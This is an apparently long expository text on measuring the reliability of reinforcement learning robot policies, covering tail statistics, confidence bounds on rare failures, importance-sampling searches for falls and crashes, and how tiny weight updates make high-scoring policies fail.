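Ending the episode at a fall, as Gymnasium's Hopper task does, is a weaker form of penalty, but it may still influence which algorithms look good. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested an algorithm that takes the lowest of ten predictions of future reward, which makes it cautious. Using the lower of two randomly chosen predictions instead clearly hurt performance on the Gym tasks, but the extra caution was unnecessary on DMC. The paper suggests that DMC's smooth rewards and lack of early endings might be the reason.

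### Statistics that look at the bad episodes

A tester who keeps the individual returns can calculate statistics other than the mean. The table shows several statistics for the walking policy at different failure probabilities, assuming that every ordinary episode scores exactly 950.

| | Never falls | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 950 | 949.1 | 941 | 860 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 28 | 90 | 270 |
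| 5% quantile | 950 | 950 | 950 | 50 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 950 | 932 | 770 | 50 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 950 | 860 | 50 | 50 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 950 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that the worst of 100 episodes is a fall | 0% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

The standard deviation changes more than the mean, but it doesn't show why. A policy that never falls could also have a standard deviation of 28 because some starting poses take longer to recover from. Unusually good episodes also raise it.

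A low quantile, called the value at risk in finance, marks off the worst part of the return distribution. The 5% quantile is the lowest return for which at least 5% of episodes score that much or less. It stays at 950 until the controller falls in 5% of episodes, then drops to 50.

The worst observed episode has no such threshold, but it depends heavily on the number of episodes run. With 100 episodes, the worst return is usually 950, and with 1,000, the worst episode is a fall 63% of the time. A policy therefore tends to look worse the more episodes it is tested on, so comparisons are fair only if every policy is tested on the same number.

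Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over the whole bad tail. *Return Capping* (2025) describes it as the expected return of the worst-performing fraction α of episodes. For the walking policy, as long as p is no larger than α,

CVaR = 950 − 900 × p / α

When α is 5% and p is 0.001, the worst 5% of episodes contain one fall for every 49 ordinary walks, so the CVaR is still 932. Someone comparing 932 with the mean of 949 probably wouldn't suspect a fall. At α = 0.1% the CVaR is 50, but estimating it takes thousands of episodes. CVaR is therefore useful mainly when α is about as small as p, the failure probability, which the tester usually doesn't know in advance.

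A mean can hide bad episodes when they are rare, though it works well when they are common. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, studied algorithms that train policies under a safety budget. In their navigation tasks, each step in which the robot breaks a safety rule adds to a cost, and the mean cost per episode is supposed to stay below 25. A policy with zero cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10 meets this budget, because its mean cost is only 10.

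Trained policies showed the same pattern. On one task, an algorithm called CPO had a mean cost of 19, within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139 and accounted for nearly three quarters of the total cost. That average was high even though CPO barely did the task, with a return of 2.9 against about 25 for the best methods. The comparison covered five algorithms on three tasks, and no policy kept the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes within the budget.

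Chan, Fishman and colleagues had already proposed measuring CVaR across the episodes of a finished policy in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019). They trained five algorithms 30 times on each of several Gym tasks and ran every final policy for 30 episodes. SAC and TD3, a similar algorithm, had the best median performance but ranked relatively poorly on the reliability of their finished policies. Thirty episodes are enough to detect this kind of variation between episodes, but a fall that happens once in a thousand episodes would appear in only 3% of such tests.

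Researchers can also train for the tail. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) trained policies for a four-legged robot to maximise CVaR at five values of α and tested them in eight unfamiliar conditions. When velocity readings drifted or motor commands arrived late, the policy trained on the worst 5% had nearly twice the mean return and CVaR of ordinary PPO. But in four of the eight conditions the most cautious policy was not uniformly the best, so a smaller α is not always better.

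### The lower confidence bound

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, start from an imaginary breakfast robot. Policy A cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the rest, while policy B always cooks a slightly less good one. Their expected returns are equal, but most people would choose B. Flageat and colleagues call the property that A lacks policy reproducibility, and they propose ranking policies by a lower confidence bound (LCB):

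LCB = mean return − α × spread

Here the user chooses α, which is unrelated to the tail fraction in CVaR. A larger α gives more weight to consistency. The paper recommends measuring the spread with MAD, which it introduces as the mean absolute deviation. However, the formula it gives is for the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the episodes' returns from the median return. The median version ignores outliers, including rare falls.

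They tested four algorithms on two tasks, the four-legged Ant and Half Cheetah, in a simulator called Brax. Two of them were SAC and TD3. The third was an evolution strategy (ES), which changes the network's weights at random and moves towards the changes that score well. The fourth, R-ES, was a version of ES that also rewards consistency. They trained each algorithm ten times and ran every final policy for 256 episodes, under five kinds of randomness, such as noisy actions or noisy observations. The results for Ant with only its usual random starting states and dynamics were:

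| | SAC | TD3 | ES | R-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 7,269 | 4,796 | 5,306 | 5,156 |
| MAD | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| LCB using MAD, α = 2,000 | 3,646 | 2,393 | 4,627 | 4,865 |
| Standard deviation (worked out from the row below) | about 770 | about 800 | about 50 | about 20 |
| LCB using standard deviation, α = 2 | 5,722 | 3,199 | 5,202 | 5,115 |

SAC ranks first on the mean and third on the LCB with MAD, which fits Flageat and colleagues' argument that users should choose a policy based on how much they value consistency. The contrast was sharper with noisy actions, where SAC had a MAD of 119 and R-ES had a MAD of 0.55. Flageat and colleagues describe the evolution strategies as more reproducible throughout, but that is too strong for Half Cheetah, where plain ES had a larger MAD than TD3 under four of the five kinds of randomness.

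SAC's two measures of spread are hard to reconcile unless some episodes went very badly. A MAD of 1.70 means half of the episodes were within 1.7 points of the median. If the returns followed a bell curve, the standard deviation would be about 2.5, but the actual figure is roughly 300 times that. The median return, 7,437, is also well above the mean. These figures are averages over training runs, so they don't show the exact pattern, but they would be consistent with a policy that loses about half its return in one episode out of twenty.

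The MAD has the same weakness in the breakfast example. If all the superb breakfasts score about the same, policy A's MAD is close to zero despite the burnt eggs, and the recommended LCB barely separates it from B. For the walking policy, the MAD is zero at any failure probability below one half. Flageat and colleagues chose the MAD because a few outliers can distort the standard deviation when there are not many episodes. That makes sense if the outliers are noise, but not if they are the failures that the user is worried about. Their appendix also gives results with the standard deviation, which is sensitive to rare failures, but SAC then returns to first place in the table unless α is raised to nearly 3.

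They also extended the MAD from returns to behaviour, for example by comparing how long each foot touches the ground in different episodes. This could distinguish two gaits that earn the same return, but it would miss a rare fall because it still takes a median.

### Counting the failures

The simplest alternative is to define a failure and report how often it happens. *Energy-Based Policy Orchestration* (2026) did this for a simulated robot that walks and positions its hand at the same time. An episode counts as a failure if the torso touches something, the base tilts by more than about 60 degrees, or its height drops below 0.3 metres. The paper reports the percentage of 20-second episodes without a failure alongside the average error in following commands.

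In one comparison, the paper's own method followed commands more accurately than a rival, but the robot fell more often when pushed. The difference was 1.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.4), or about 14 extra falls over 768 episodes. The paper excludes the four seconds after each push from its average command-following error, so that average alone would have favoured the method that fell more.

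A failure rate is easy to understand, and it doesn't depend on how the reward weighs speed against posture. But it does depend on how failure is defined. Changing the tilt limit from 60 to 45 degrees could change the count, and a gentle stumble to the floor counts the same as a violent crash. Failure rates from small samples are also imprecise, since a policy with no falls in 100 episodes could easily have a failure probability of 1%.

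### The case for the mean

Most DMC papers test whether one algorithm learns better than another, and the mean is still a reasonable choice for that. On the dog and humanoid tasks, for example, the gap between SAC and the newer methods is clear without tail statistics.

The mean also takes fewer episodes to estimate reliably than CVaR does, because every episode contributes to it, while the CVaR over the worst 5% of 50 episodes rests on only two or three. Means are also easier to combine. If ten runs have the same number of episodes, averaging their means gives the mean of all the episodes, but averaging their CVaRs generally doesn't give the CVaR of the whole set. And nearly every DMC paper since 2018 has reported returns, so new results can be compared with earlier ones.

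A higher mean can also come with greater reliability. When Bjorck and colleagues stabilised their algorithm, the average score on the five tasks rose from 405 to 594 and the standard deviation between runs fell from 181 to 82, probably in large part because fewer runs failed completely. Frequent failures within a policy's episodes also lower the mean noticeably. The walking policy loses 90 points if it falls in one episode out of ten.

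Reporting failures next to the mean would take little extra work, because the tester has already simulated the episodes and only has to define a failure and count how many occurred. A mean return of 900 could be reported as "900, with 2 failures in 50 episodes", which is hardly longer.

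## How many episodes does it take to find a rare failure, and can a search find it sooner?

A tester who runs 50 episodes without a fall knows only that falls are fairly rare. The tester can then calculate the highest failure probability that is still compatible with that result.

If a policy fails with probability p and the episodes are independent, the chance that n episodes in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester picks a small number δ, usually 0.05, and rules out every p for which a clean test would have had a chance below δ. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = δ. With confidence 1 − δ, therefore,

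p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, the right-hand side is close to 3/n when n is more than a few dozen, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Episodes without a failure | Highest failure probability at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

Five episodes without a fall do not rule out a policy that falls in 40% of episodes. When a test already has many episodes, halving the upper bound on the failure rate takes twice as many.

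The same reasoning applies to operating time. *ReLoco* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that walked and ran outdoors for about ten minutes in total without falling. If falls occur at a constant average rate, this result is compatible with a rate of up to three falls per ten minutes, or one every 200 seconds. Simulated tests are usually longer. *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026) reports 21 falls in 1,024 simulated episodes of 30 seconds each, which puts the failure probability per episode between about 1.3% and 3.1%. If there had been no falls, the upper bound would have been 0.29%.

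### Tests with some failures

A version of the bound covers tests in which some episodes fail. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use it in *CORE-RL* to decide whether to accept a policy from a supplier who does not reveal how it works. To show with 90% confidence that the failure probability is at most 5%, a tester needs 45 episodes if none of them fails, 77 if one fails, 306 if ten fail and 2,275 if a hundred fail. In the last case the observed failure rate is 4.4%, which is so close to the limit that it takes many episodes to show that the true rate is below it.

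These numbers apply when episodes are independent. MuJoCo is deterministic, so without added noise, a thousand runs of a deterministic policy from the same starting state count as one episode. GS and colleagues avoid this by drawing a new starting state and new noise for each episode.

The numbers also hold only if the tester fixes the length of the test in advance. GS and colleagues suggest extending a test for as long as certification looks feasible, but this makes the same thresholds too lenient. A policy that fails exactly 5% of the time has a 10% chance of completing 45 episodes without a failure. If the tester extends the test to 77 episodes after a single failure, the policy's chance of passing rises to about 14.5%.

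Measuring a failure probability takes more episodes than bounding it. If a controller fails with probability p in each episode, random testing needs 1/p episodes on average to produce one failure. After k failures, the estimate of p has a relative error of about 1/√k, so reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 failures, or about 100/p episodes.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that is worth deploying only if it crashes less than once per 100 million miles. By the bound above, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million miles without a crash.

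### A humanoid that falls once in 110,000 episodes

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind wanted to know how well random testing works on a policy that is already very reliable. They changed DMC's humanoid standing task so that an episode ended in a catastrophic failure, with a large negative reward, as soon as the head dropped below 0.7 metres. Each episode began from a standing pose instead of DMC's usual random one. They collected about 60 million of these poses from 100,000 runs of another trained policy, leaving out the first ten seconds of each run and every run that ended in a fall. A policy could therefore stay upright from any of the starting poses.

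They trained five policies with the D4PG algorithm, each for about 275,000 episodes, and tested the version from each training run that looked safest. They ran five million random episodes per policy to measure the failure probabilities directly. The median policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes, and the rates ranged from one fall in 60,000 episodes to one in 180,000.

In a test of 50 episodes, a typical number in DMC papers, the median policy would have had about a 1 in 2,200 chance of falling at least once. Even in 300,000 random episodes, more than it needed for its whole training, it would have had about a 6.5% chance of never falling.

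### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

A search could save time by starting episodes only from the poses most likely to lead to a fall. To find those poses, the tester needs a model that predicts the chance of a fall from a given pose. But 300,000 episodes with the finished policy produce only about three falls, far too few to train that model.

Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on earlier versions of the same policy, which fell much more often. The training run had already produced these episodes, so they didn't need to run new ones. They kept the last 200,000 episodes and discarded the earliest ones, in which the policy fell very frequently. The training algorithm had also added random noise to the actions, in amounts that varied between episodes, which caused more falls. The predictor takes the starting pose, the stage of training and the amount of noise,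 and outputs the probability of a fall.

For a new pose, it finds the 32 most similar poses in the training data and averages their outcomes, giving more weight to the closest. If none is very similar, the predicted failure probability moves towards one half. That is extremely high for such a reliable policy, so the search tends to try unfamiliar poses.

The method works best if the chance of a fall is roughly the difficulty of the pose multiplied by the weakness of the policy. The weak versions then show which poses are difficult. The predictor's estimate of the final policy's weakness may be far off, but that error multiplies every prediction by the same factor, so the order of the poses doesn't change.

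If the predictor were perfect, the fastest search would repeat the single most dangerous pose until the humanoid fell. Since it isn't, the search needs some variety:

1. Draw 10,000 starting poses at random.
2. Use the predictor to find the most dangerous one.
3. Run the policy from that pose.
4. If the humanoid stays up, start again with 10,000 new poses.

This method found a fall after a median of 33 episodes, while random testing needed about 3,100 times as many. Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which reruns the poses that caused falls during training, starting with the most recent.

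| Episodes needed to find a fall | Median of five policies | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 110,000 | 60,000–180,000 |
| Rerunning training failures | 10,000 | 9,000–220,000 |
| Learned predictor | 33 | 19–56 |

The simpler method can miss failures, because a policy may learn to handle the poses that made it fall in training and still fall from others. For one of the five policies, none of the old poses caused a fall, so the search had to go back to random testing.

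The speedup was smaller in time than in episodes, because the predictor also needs training. Random testing took an average of 77 hours to find a fall. The search took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, which made it about 61 times faster. The gain did not depend on careful tuning. With 1,000 candidate poses per round instead of 10,000, the median rose to 173 episodes, and with 100,000 it dropped to 11.

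In a second experiment, a policy drove a simulated racing car. The starting condition was the shape of the track, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The search needed a median of 5 episodes to find a crash, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

### Turning a search into a probability

Finding a fall in 33 episodes proves that the policy can fall, but it doesn't show how often it falls in normal use, because the search favors unusually dangerous starting poses. Importance sampling corrects for this bias. The tester runs episodes from dangerous poses more often than those poses occur in normal use and gives each resulting failure less weight.

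Let p(x) be the frequency of the starting state x in normal use, q(x) its frequency in the test, and f(x) the chance of failure from x. The overall failure probability, written P here to avoid confusion with p(x), is the sum of p(x) f(x) over all starting states. In the test, each failure from x counts as

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

and the estimate is the total weight of the failures divided by the number of episodes. If the test uses a start ten times as often as it occurs, each failure from it counts as a tenth. On average an episode contributes

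Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · f(x) = Σ p(x) f(x) = P

so the estimate is unbiased, provided that q(x) is above zero wherever a failure is possible.

The choice of q does affect the variance. For a single episode it is

variance = Σ p(x)² f(x) / q(x) − P²

and only the first term depends on q. Because the values of q(x) add up to 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(Σ p(x) √f(x))² ≤ Σ p(x)² f(x) / q(x)

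The two sides are equal when q(x) is proportional to p(x)·√f(x), so this is the best way to distribute the tests.

Suppose 1% of starts are hard and the controller fails from them with probability 0.01, while the other 99% are easy and it fails from them with probability 0.000001. The overall failure probability is about 1 in 9,900. For the hard starts, p(x)·√f(x) is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and for the easy ones it is 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099. The best test therefore runs about half of its episodes from each group. Each failure from a hard start then counts as about 0.02 of a failure, and each failure from an easy start counts as about 2 failures.

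| Distribution of the tests | Share on hard starts | Variance per episode | Episodes for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in normal use | 1% | 0.000101 | 990,000 |
| In proportion to p(x)·√f(x) | 50% | 0.0000039 | 39,000 |
| In proportion to p(x)·f(x) | 99% | 0.000101 | 990,000 |

The best distribution reduces the variance about 25-fold. The distribution in the last row gives exactly the same variance as random testing, even though it assigns each group a share of the tests equal to its share of the failures. So few tests go to the easy starts that a single failure there would count as about 100 and throw the estimate off.

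The square root matters because the starting state doesn't fully determine the outcome here. If every start either always failed or never failed, f(x) would always be 1 or 0, so taking the square root would change nothing, and the ideal test would use only failing starts.

In practice f(x) is unknown, so Uesato and colleagues used the predictor's output instead. They drew random poses, kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure chance, and ran the policy only from those. An inaccurate predictor makes the estimate less efficient but doesn't bias it, as long as the predicted chance is never zero.

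With this method, 15,000 episodes were enough to estimate the humanoid's failure probability to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability. Random testing needed 510,000. For the racing car, the method needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000. These 34-fold and roughly 15-fold savings are much smaller than the savings in finding a first failure. A search only has to find one kind of failure, whereas an estimate has to cover every kind that contributes much to the total probability.

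### Choosing the safest of 50 policies

Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy, saved at regular intervals during training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so a tester using only random episodes would have had to pick one of those 36 arbitrarily. Importance sampling quickly identified the weak versions, and the version selected with it was less than a third as likely to fall as the one selected by random testing.

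To check the ranking, they ran 160,000 random episodes for each version, or eight million in total, which took 231 processor-days. The failure probability did not decrease steadily during training, and the last version was not the safest. But the mean return usually rises fairly steadily, so the common practice of keeping the final policy, or the one with the highest mean return, can miss a version that falls less often.

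### When the predictor misses something

This approach assumes that weaker policies fail in ways similar to the final one. They may not. For example, a weak policy might fall mostly because it reacts slowly to a forward lean. Later training could fix this but introduce a problem that appears in none of the old data, such as crossing its feet after a particular twist.

Suppose the previous example also has a second group of hard starts, again 1% of the total and again failing with chance 0.01, which the predictor mistakes for easy ones. The true failure probability is then about 1 in 5,000. In a test of 10,000 episodes, only about 50 begin from this second group, and there is a 60% chance that none of them fails. In that case, the tester would see about 50 failures, all from the group the predictor recognised, and estimate a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000, half the true value, with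 an apparent error of only 14%.

Importance sampling is still unbiased in this case, meaning that the average estimate over many tests is correct. In 40% of tests, at least one overlooked failure appears and counts as about 2, which raises the estimate. In the other 60%, none appears and the estimate is too low. A tester who runs only one test will therefore probably get an estimate that is too low.

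Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They point out that a predictor trained on weaker policies usually overestimates the danger, which wastes some episodes but does little harm. They also suggest running random tests alongside, and trusting their results if they find several failures. This takes at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone.

The best evidence that the predictor missed little is that its estimates matched the results of a very long random test, which took 20 million episodes for the humanoid. This is convincing for these policies, but it relies on the kind of test that the method is meant to replace, and nobody could run a long enough test for a policy that fails once in a billion episodes.

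A tester can also keep correcting the predictor. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) first trains a predictor on a substitute agent, then updates it with each result from the agent under test. This should help when the two agents fail somewhat differently, but it helps less when the failures unique to the agent under test are so rare that testing seldom produces one.

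### Searching only over starting states

The search chooses a starting pose and nothing else. Uesato and colleagues deliberately kept to the range of poses on which they trained the policy, so every fall they found could also occur in an ordinary episode. This is what gives the failure probability a clear meaning. It also means that the result doesn't cover pushes, faulty sensors or a slippery floor, and a policy that falls once in 110,000 episodes here might fall constantly if any of those changed. (Disturbances chosen to be as harmful as possible need a different kind of test.)

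The method also can't save much time if the starting state has little effect on whether the policy fails. When a policy falls because of random events in the middle of an episode, every start is about equally dangerous, so there is no pattern for the predictor to learn.

In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (July 2026), Lin, Meng and Zheng tested policies on four Gymnasium tasks with a method that needs no training data, and their results show how much the gain from searching can vary. The tester states in advance which starting states should be hardest, such as a cart-pole that starts at high speed. The method tries those first while spreading its tests across the whole range of starting states.

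| Average tests to find a failure | Cart-pole | Lunar lander | Mountain car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| Hardest starts first | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz, a search guided by reward | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |

Trying the hardest starts first found a failure almost eight times faster than random testing on the cart-pole, but only 2.4 times faster on the humanoid. Even the 2.4 is probably an overestimate, because the 20 random searches used for comparison happened to take somewhat longer than expected. They gave a figure of 1,261 tests, whereas the humanoid policy failed in 112 of 100,000 random tests, which implies an average of 893 tests to find a failure.

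MDPFuzz did no better than random testing on three of the four tasks. It looks for starts that lead to low rewards, but in the cart-pole task every successful episode earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish a near failure from a comfortable success. In the mountain-car task, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, slower successes earn less, and MDPFuzz beat every other method. On the humanoid, two other methods, one of them also guided by reward, needed more tests than random testing, and a third was only slightly faster.

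The contrast with the 3,100-fold gain of 2018 probably has several causes. The earlier search learned from about 200,000 episodes of the policy's own training, while Lin and colleagues relied on a general idea of what is difficult. Their humanoid also starts almost the same way each time, with every joint position and velocity within 0.01 of a standard pose. Lin and colleagues found that the failing starts sometimes form solid blocks and sometimes isolated points. A search that finds the edge of a block can then find the rest of it, but the results around an isolated point don't show that a failure is near. Since foot contacts amplify small differences, scattered failures are at least plausible for walking robots.

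### A quadruped that fails 3.6 times in 10,000

Later work extends importance sampling to events during the episode. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, simulated a four-legged Go2 robot in MuJoCo on ground with bumps and dips of up to 10 centimetres. An episode counted as a failure if the robot fell, took a hard knock to the body or thigh, got stuck, or didn't reach the end of the terrain in time.

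At each step, a learned risk model scores 10,000 possible bumps of different positions, widths and heights. If any of them looks dangerous enough, the simulator becomes more likely to pick the risky ones, and it records the ratio by which this changed the probability of the bump it picked. The episode's weight is the product of these ratios over all steps. The simulator also reserves 1% of the probability for an even choice among all bumps, so that every terrain remains possible.

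The original policy failed in about 3.58 of every 10,000 episodes. According to calculations by He and colleagues, it would take about 2,800 episodes with random terrain to see one failure and 280,000 to see a hundred. They ran about 120,000 episodes with the biased terrain, and the policy failed at least 681 times. The same number of episodes with random terrain would have produced about 43 failures.

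More failures do not automatically give a better estimate, because the weights can be very uneven. A product of up to 30 ratios can be tiny in most episodes and large in a few, and those few then dominate the result. A common check is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which equals the number of episodes when all weights are the same. He and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate. Their 50 weighted trials had an effective sample size of only 12.4, and the estimated failure rate of the improved system, 3.7%, came with an interval from 1.3% to 6.6%.

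They used the same risk model to collect difficult training examples for a second, specialist policy, which takes over when the situation looks dangerous. This lowered the Go2's estimated failure rate to 1.47 in 10,000. A good part of the improvement came after training, when they lowered the threshold for handing over to the specialist and the rate fell from 2.43 to 1.47 in 10,000.

A weakness of the comparison is that the same risk model determines the training terrain, the test terrain and when the specialist takes over. If it underestimates the risk of some kind of bump, the specialist gets little practice on it, the system doesn't switch to the specialist when it appears, and the test rarely includes it. The estimate is still unbiased in principle, but a single test would probably give too low a figure, as in the example of the overlooked starts. A separate risk model for the evaluation,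 or a long random test of the final system, would make the improvement more convincing.

### Certifying a set of starting states

An engineer may want a guarantee for a whole region of starting states, such as every combination of speed and distance from which a car should be able to brake in time. Engineers often calculate these regions from a simplified model, so some states inside them may be unsafe in reality. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) tests such a region in a more detailed simulator and calculates an upper limit on the chance that a starting state drawn from it leads to a failure.

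Their method first explores the region, concentrating on states where a statistical model is unsure whether the controller will fail, and draws a boundary around the part that seems dangerous. It then draws a fraction α of the test episodes from the dangerous part and the rest from the whole region as in normal use. Because of this mixture, no weight can exceed

w_max = 1 / (1 − α)

Such a limit matters because a test can cover every region where failures occur and still give an estimate with infinite variance if it visits parts of those regions too seldom. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, and add that even a finite variance does not guarantee a stable estimate from a limited number of episodes.

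With the weights limited, Dietrich and colleagues prove that with confidence 1 − β the failure probability is at most

mean + √(2V·ln(2/β) / N) + 7·ln(2/β)·w_max / (3(N − 1))

Here N is the number of episodes, and the mean and the variance V are calculated from the weighted outcomes in the test. If the search has found the dangerous part accurately, V is small and the gap between the limit and the true value shrinks at a rate close to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for random testing.

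They tested this on a simulated car that has to brake behind another car. They calculated the region assuming hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated gentler braking, at 3. About 0.85% of the starts led to a collision, all in a thin strip along the edge of the region. The new limit approached 0.85% much faster than the limit from random testing did.

Importance sampling was only slightly better than random testing for a quadrotor drone that had to stay between two heights. With a million episodes and a very high confidence level, importance sampling gave an upper limit of 1.38% on the failure rate and random testing gave 1.43%, while the true rate was about 1.37%. The drone's state has 12 dimensions, and the boundary the method drew did not contain all the failures.

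Both systems fail in roughly one start out of a hundred, which is frequent for this section. A very reliable policy may produce no failures in the test. The mean and variance are then zero, but at 95% confidence the formula's last term still gives an upper limit of about 8.6·w_max/N on the failure rate. With half the tests in the dangerous part, that is about 17/N, much worse than the 3/N from a random test with no failures. This kind of certificate therefore improves on random testing only when the search finds failures.

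### Collisions in a commercial truck planner

Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes one of AST's best-known uses, a search for the most likely flight paths that led to a mid-air collision when aircraft used a prototype collision-avoidance system. AST treats the search as a reinforcement learning problem in which a second agent chooses the disturbances and earns reward for making the system fail by plausible means.

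Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied AST to a truck-driving planner from the commercial developer Torc Robotics. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the disturbance is an error in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. At each step, the AST agent's reward is the log probability of the error it chose, so less probable errors give it a lower reward. If the episode ends without a collision, the agent also receives a large penalty that grows with the smallest distance between the vehicles.

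They compared AST with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), which trains a generative model to produce dangerous disturbances. DiFS starts with 500 random error sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, and trains the model to produce similar ones. It then samples new sequences from the model and repeats the selection and training.

| | Random testing | AST | DiFS |
|---|---|---|---|
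| Training episodes | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Test episodes | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Episodes with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of the errors | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |

Random testing ran for 26 hours and found no collisions. By the zero-failure bound, the planner's collision probability in this scenario is below 0.15% at 95% confidence. A simple textbook planner collided in 40.1% of random episodes, so a planner that weak doesn't need a search to find its failures.

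AST found collisions far more often than DiFS, but the 94.6% measures how well the agent learned to cause collisions, not how likely the truck is to fail. Judging by their log-probabilities, the errors AST used seem to have been many orders of magnitude less likely than those from DiFS, although episode length also affects these totals. According to Warner and colleagues, the DiFS errors were about as likely as ordinary random ones. DiFS also found a wider variety of collisions, while AST tended to repeat similar ones. An engineer who wants to know what might plausibly go wrong may well find the nine collisions from DiFS more useful than the hundreds from AST.

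Four of those nine were not clearly the planner's fault, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically can to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

They did not reweight the collisions into an overall failure probability, and that probability would have depended heavily on their model of the sensor errors. They modeled these errors as bell-shaped and growing with distance, rather than measuring real sensors. They describe the model as an upper limit, reasoning that a sensor that meets the specification makes smaller errors and so should be at least as safe.

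That reasoning covers the size of the errors better than their pattern. The model treats the error at each step as independent of the one before, which makes a long run of errors in the same direction extremely unlikely. A real sensor with a calibration fault could produce such a run, even if each error were small. Such runs matter here because Warner and colleagues found that the collisions required a consistent bias to the left.

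## Why can a tiny change make a high-scoring policy fail?

Some policies fail after changes too small to see on screen, such as one more training step or tilting the simulated robot's torso by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. Researchers have measured this sensitivity by making small changes to the policy and to the starting state.

### One more training step

θ is the full list of weights in a policy's network, and R(θ) is the return the policy collects from one fixed starting state. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) calls the mapping from θ to R(θ) the return landscape. The simulator and the policy are deterministic in its experiments, so every θ has exactly one return, and any roughness in the landscape comes only from differences in the weights.

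They trained PPO, TD3 and SAC 20 times each and saved ten versions of the policy from each training run, which gave them 600 policies. They tested each policy as follows:

1. Give the policy one more training update, based on a random batch of experience.
2. Run the updated policy for up to 1,000 steps and record its return.
3. Go back to the original weights and repeat with a new batch, 1,000 times in all.

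A single update changes a policy's weights very little. TD3 and SAC used a learning rate of 0.0003, and with their optimiser, one update typically moves each weight by no more than about that amount.

To measure how often an update ruins a policy, they defined the left-tail probability:

left-tail probability = P(0 ≤ return < ½ × mode)

The mode is the most common return among the updated policies. If it is about 5,000, the left-tail probability is the fraction of policies that score below 2,500. Rahn and colleagues chose the mode because the mean of a lopsided distribution may not match any typical behaviour.

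Policies with similar mean returns had very different left tails. Some almost never lost half their return after an update, while others did so after up to about 100 of 1,000 updates, even though the updated copies of each policy had almost identical weights. A low left-tail probability does not by itself make a policy good because, as Rahn and colleagues point out, a policy that always scores badly has little return to lose.

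Most of these results come from the Brax simulator and its versions of the Gym tasks. An appendix reports a similar pattern for TD3 and SAC, the only algorithms tested on DMC, across five tasks (walking and running for a four-legged robot, and standing, walking and running for the humanoid). For some policies on the four-legged "walk" task, the returns of the updated copies had a standard deviation of roughly 400 points. The humanoid "run" results are weaker evidence about good controllers, because no policy averaged as much as 200 points, which is not much more than standing still earns.

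### A sudden misstep

A policy could lose half its return by walking a little worse throughout the episode or by failing at one moment. To find out which, Rahn and colleagues took ten known-fragile TD3 policies per Brax task. They compared two updated copies of each policy, one with a return close to the mean and one whose return had collapsed.

In nearly all the pairs, both copies earned reward at almost the same rate until the failing copy made a sudden misstep. On Walker2D, a two-legged task, the copy fell, which ended the episode. On Half Cheetah, it got stuck in a position that earned almost no reward, although it sometimes recovered and returned to its earlier rate.

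Two SAC policies for the one-legged Hopper had similar returns but visibly different gaits. One moved in a curved posture and was sometimes faster, but its returns after updates had a heavy left tail. The other hopped upright, sometimes more slowly, and kept nearly the same return after every update. A plausible explanation is that the curved gait leaves less margin for error, so a slightly different push from one motor is enough to tip the robot over.

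The left-tail probability measures how close a policy is to policies that fail. It is not the probability of failure in use, because an operator normally stops updating a policy before using it. Rahn and colleagues suggest that a policy with a thin left tail may cope better with unexpected disturbances, but they did not test this.

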